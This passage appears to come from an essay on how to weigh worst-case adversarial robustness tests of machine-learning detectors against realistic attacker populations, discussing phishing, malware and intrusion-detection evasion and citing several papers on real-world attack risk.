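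On the platform with a million uploads, 1,000 of them bad, the detector catches 40% of the bad uploads from skilled uploaders and 95% of the rest. If every bad uploader is skilled, it catches 400 bad uploads. If only one in ten is skilled, it catches 895. An operator who knows the mix of attackers can therefore reasonably keep a detector that does badly in a worst-case test.

But the evidence about that mix is incomplete. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the network classified with low confidence, so they would not include a page it confidently classified as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

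*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks and objects that some were the work of academics without malicious intent, and that others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. This is a fair criticism of those cases, but a demonstration by academics on a production system still shows that someone with a motive could later attack it.

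Attackers can do a great deal of damage without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the best one, which is like a gradient attack with less guidance. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes simple blind changes as the most practical attacks, because they need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. If that is right, the simple-transformation baseline is the part of a test that best predicts everyday losses, and even unskilled attackers can evade a detector that fails it.

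A worst-case result should also count for more when a single successful evasion can do more harm. A spam filter that stops nine messages in ten prevents most of the harm from spam, but a hospital that blocks the same share of malicious attachments can still lose its records to one that gets through.
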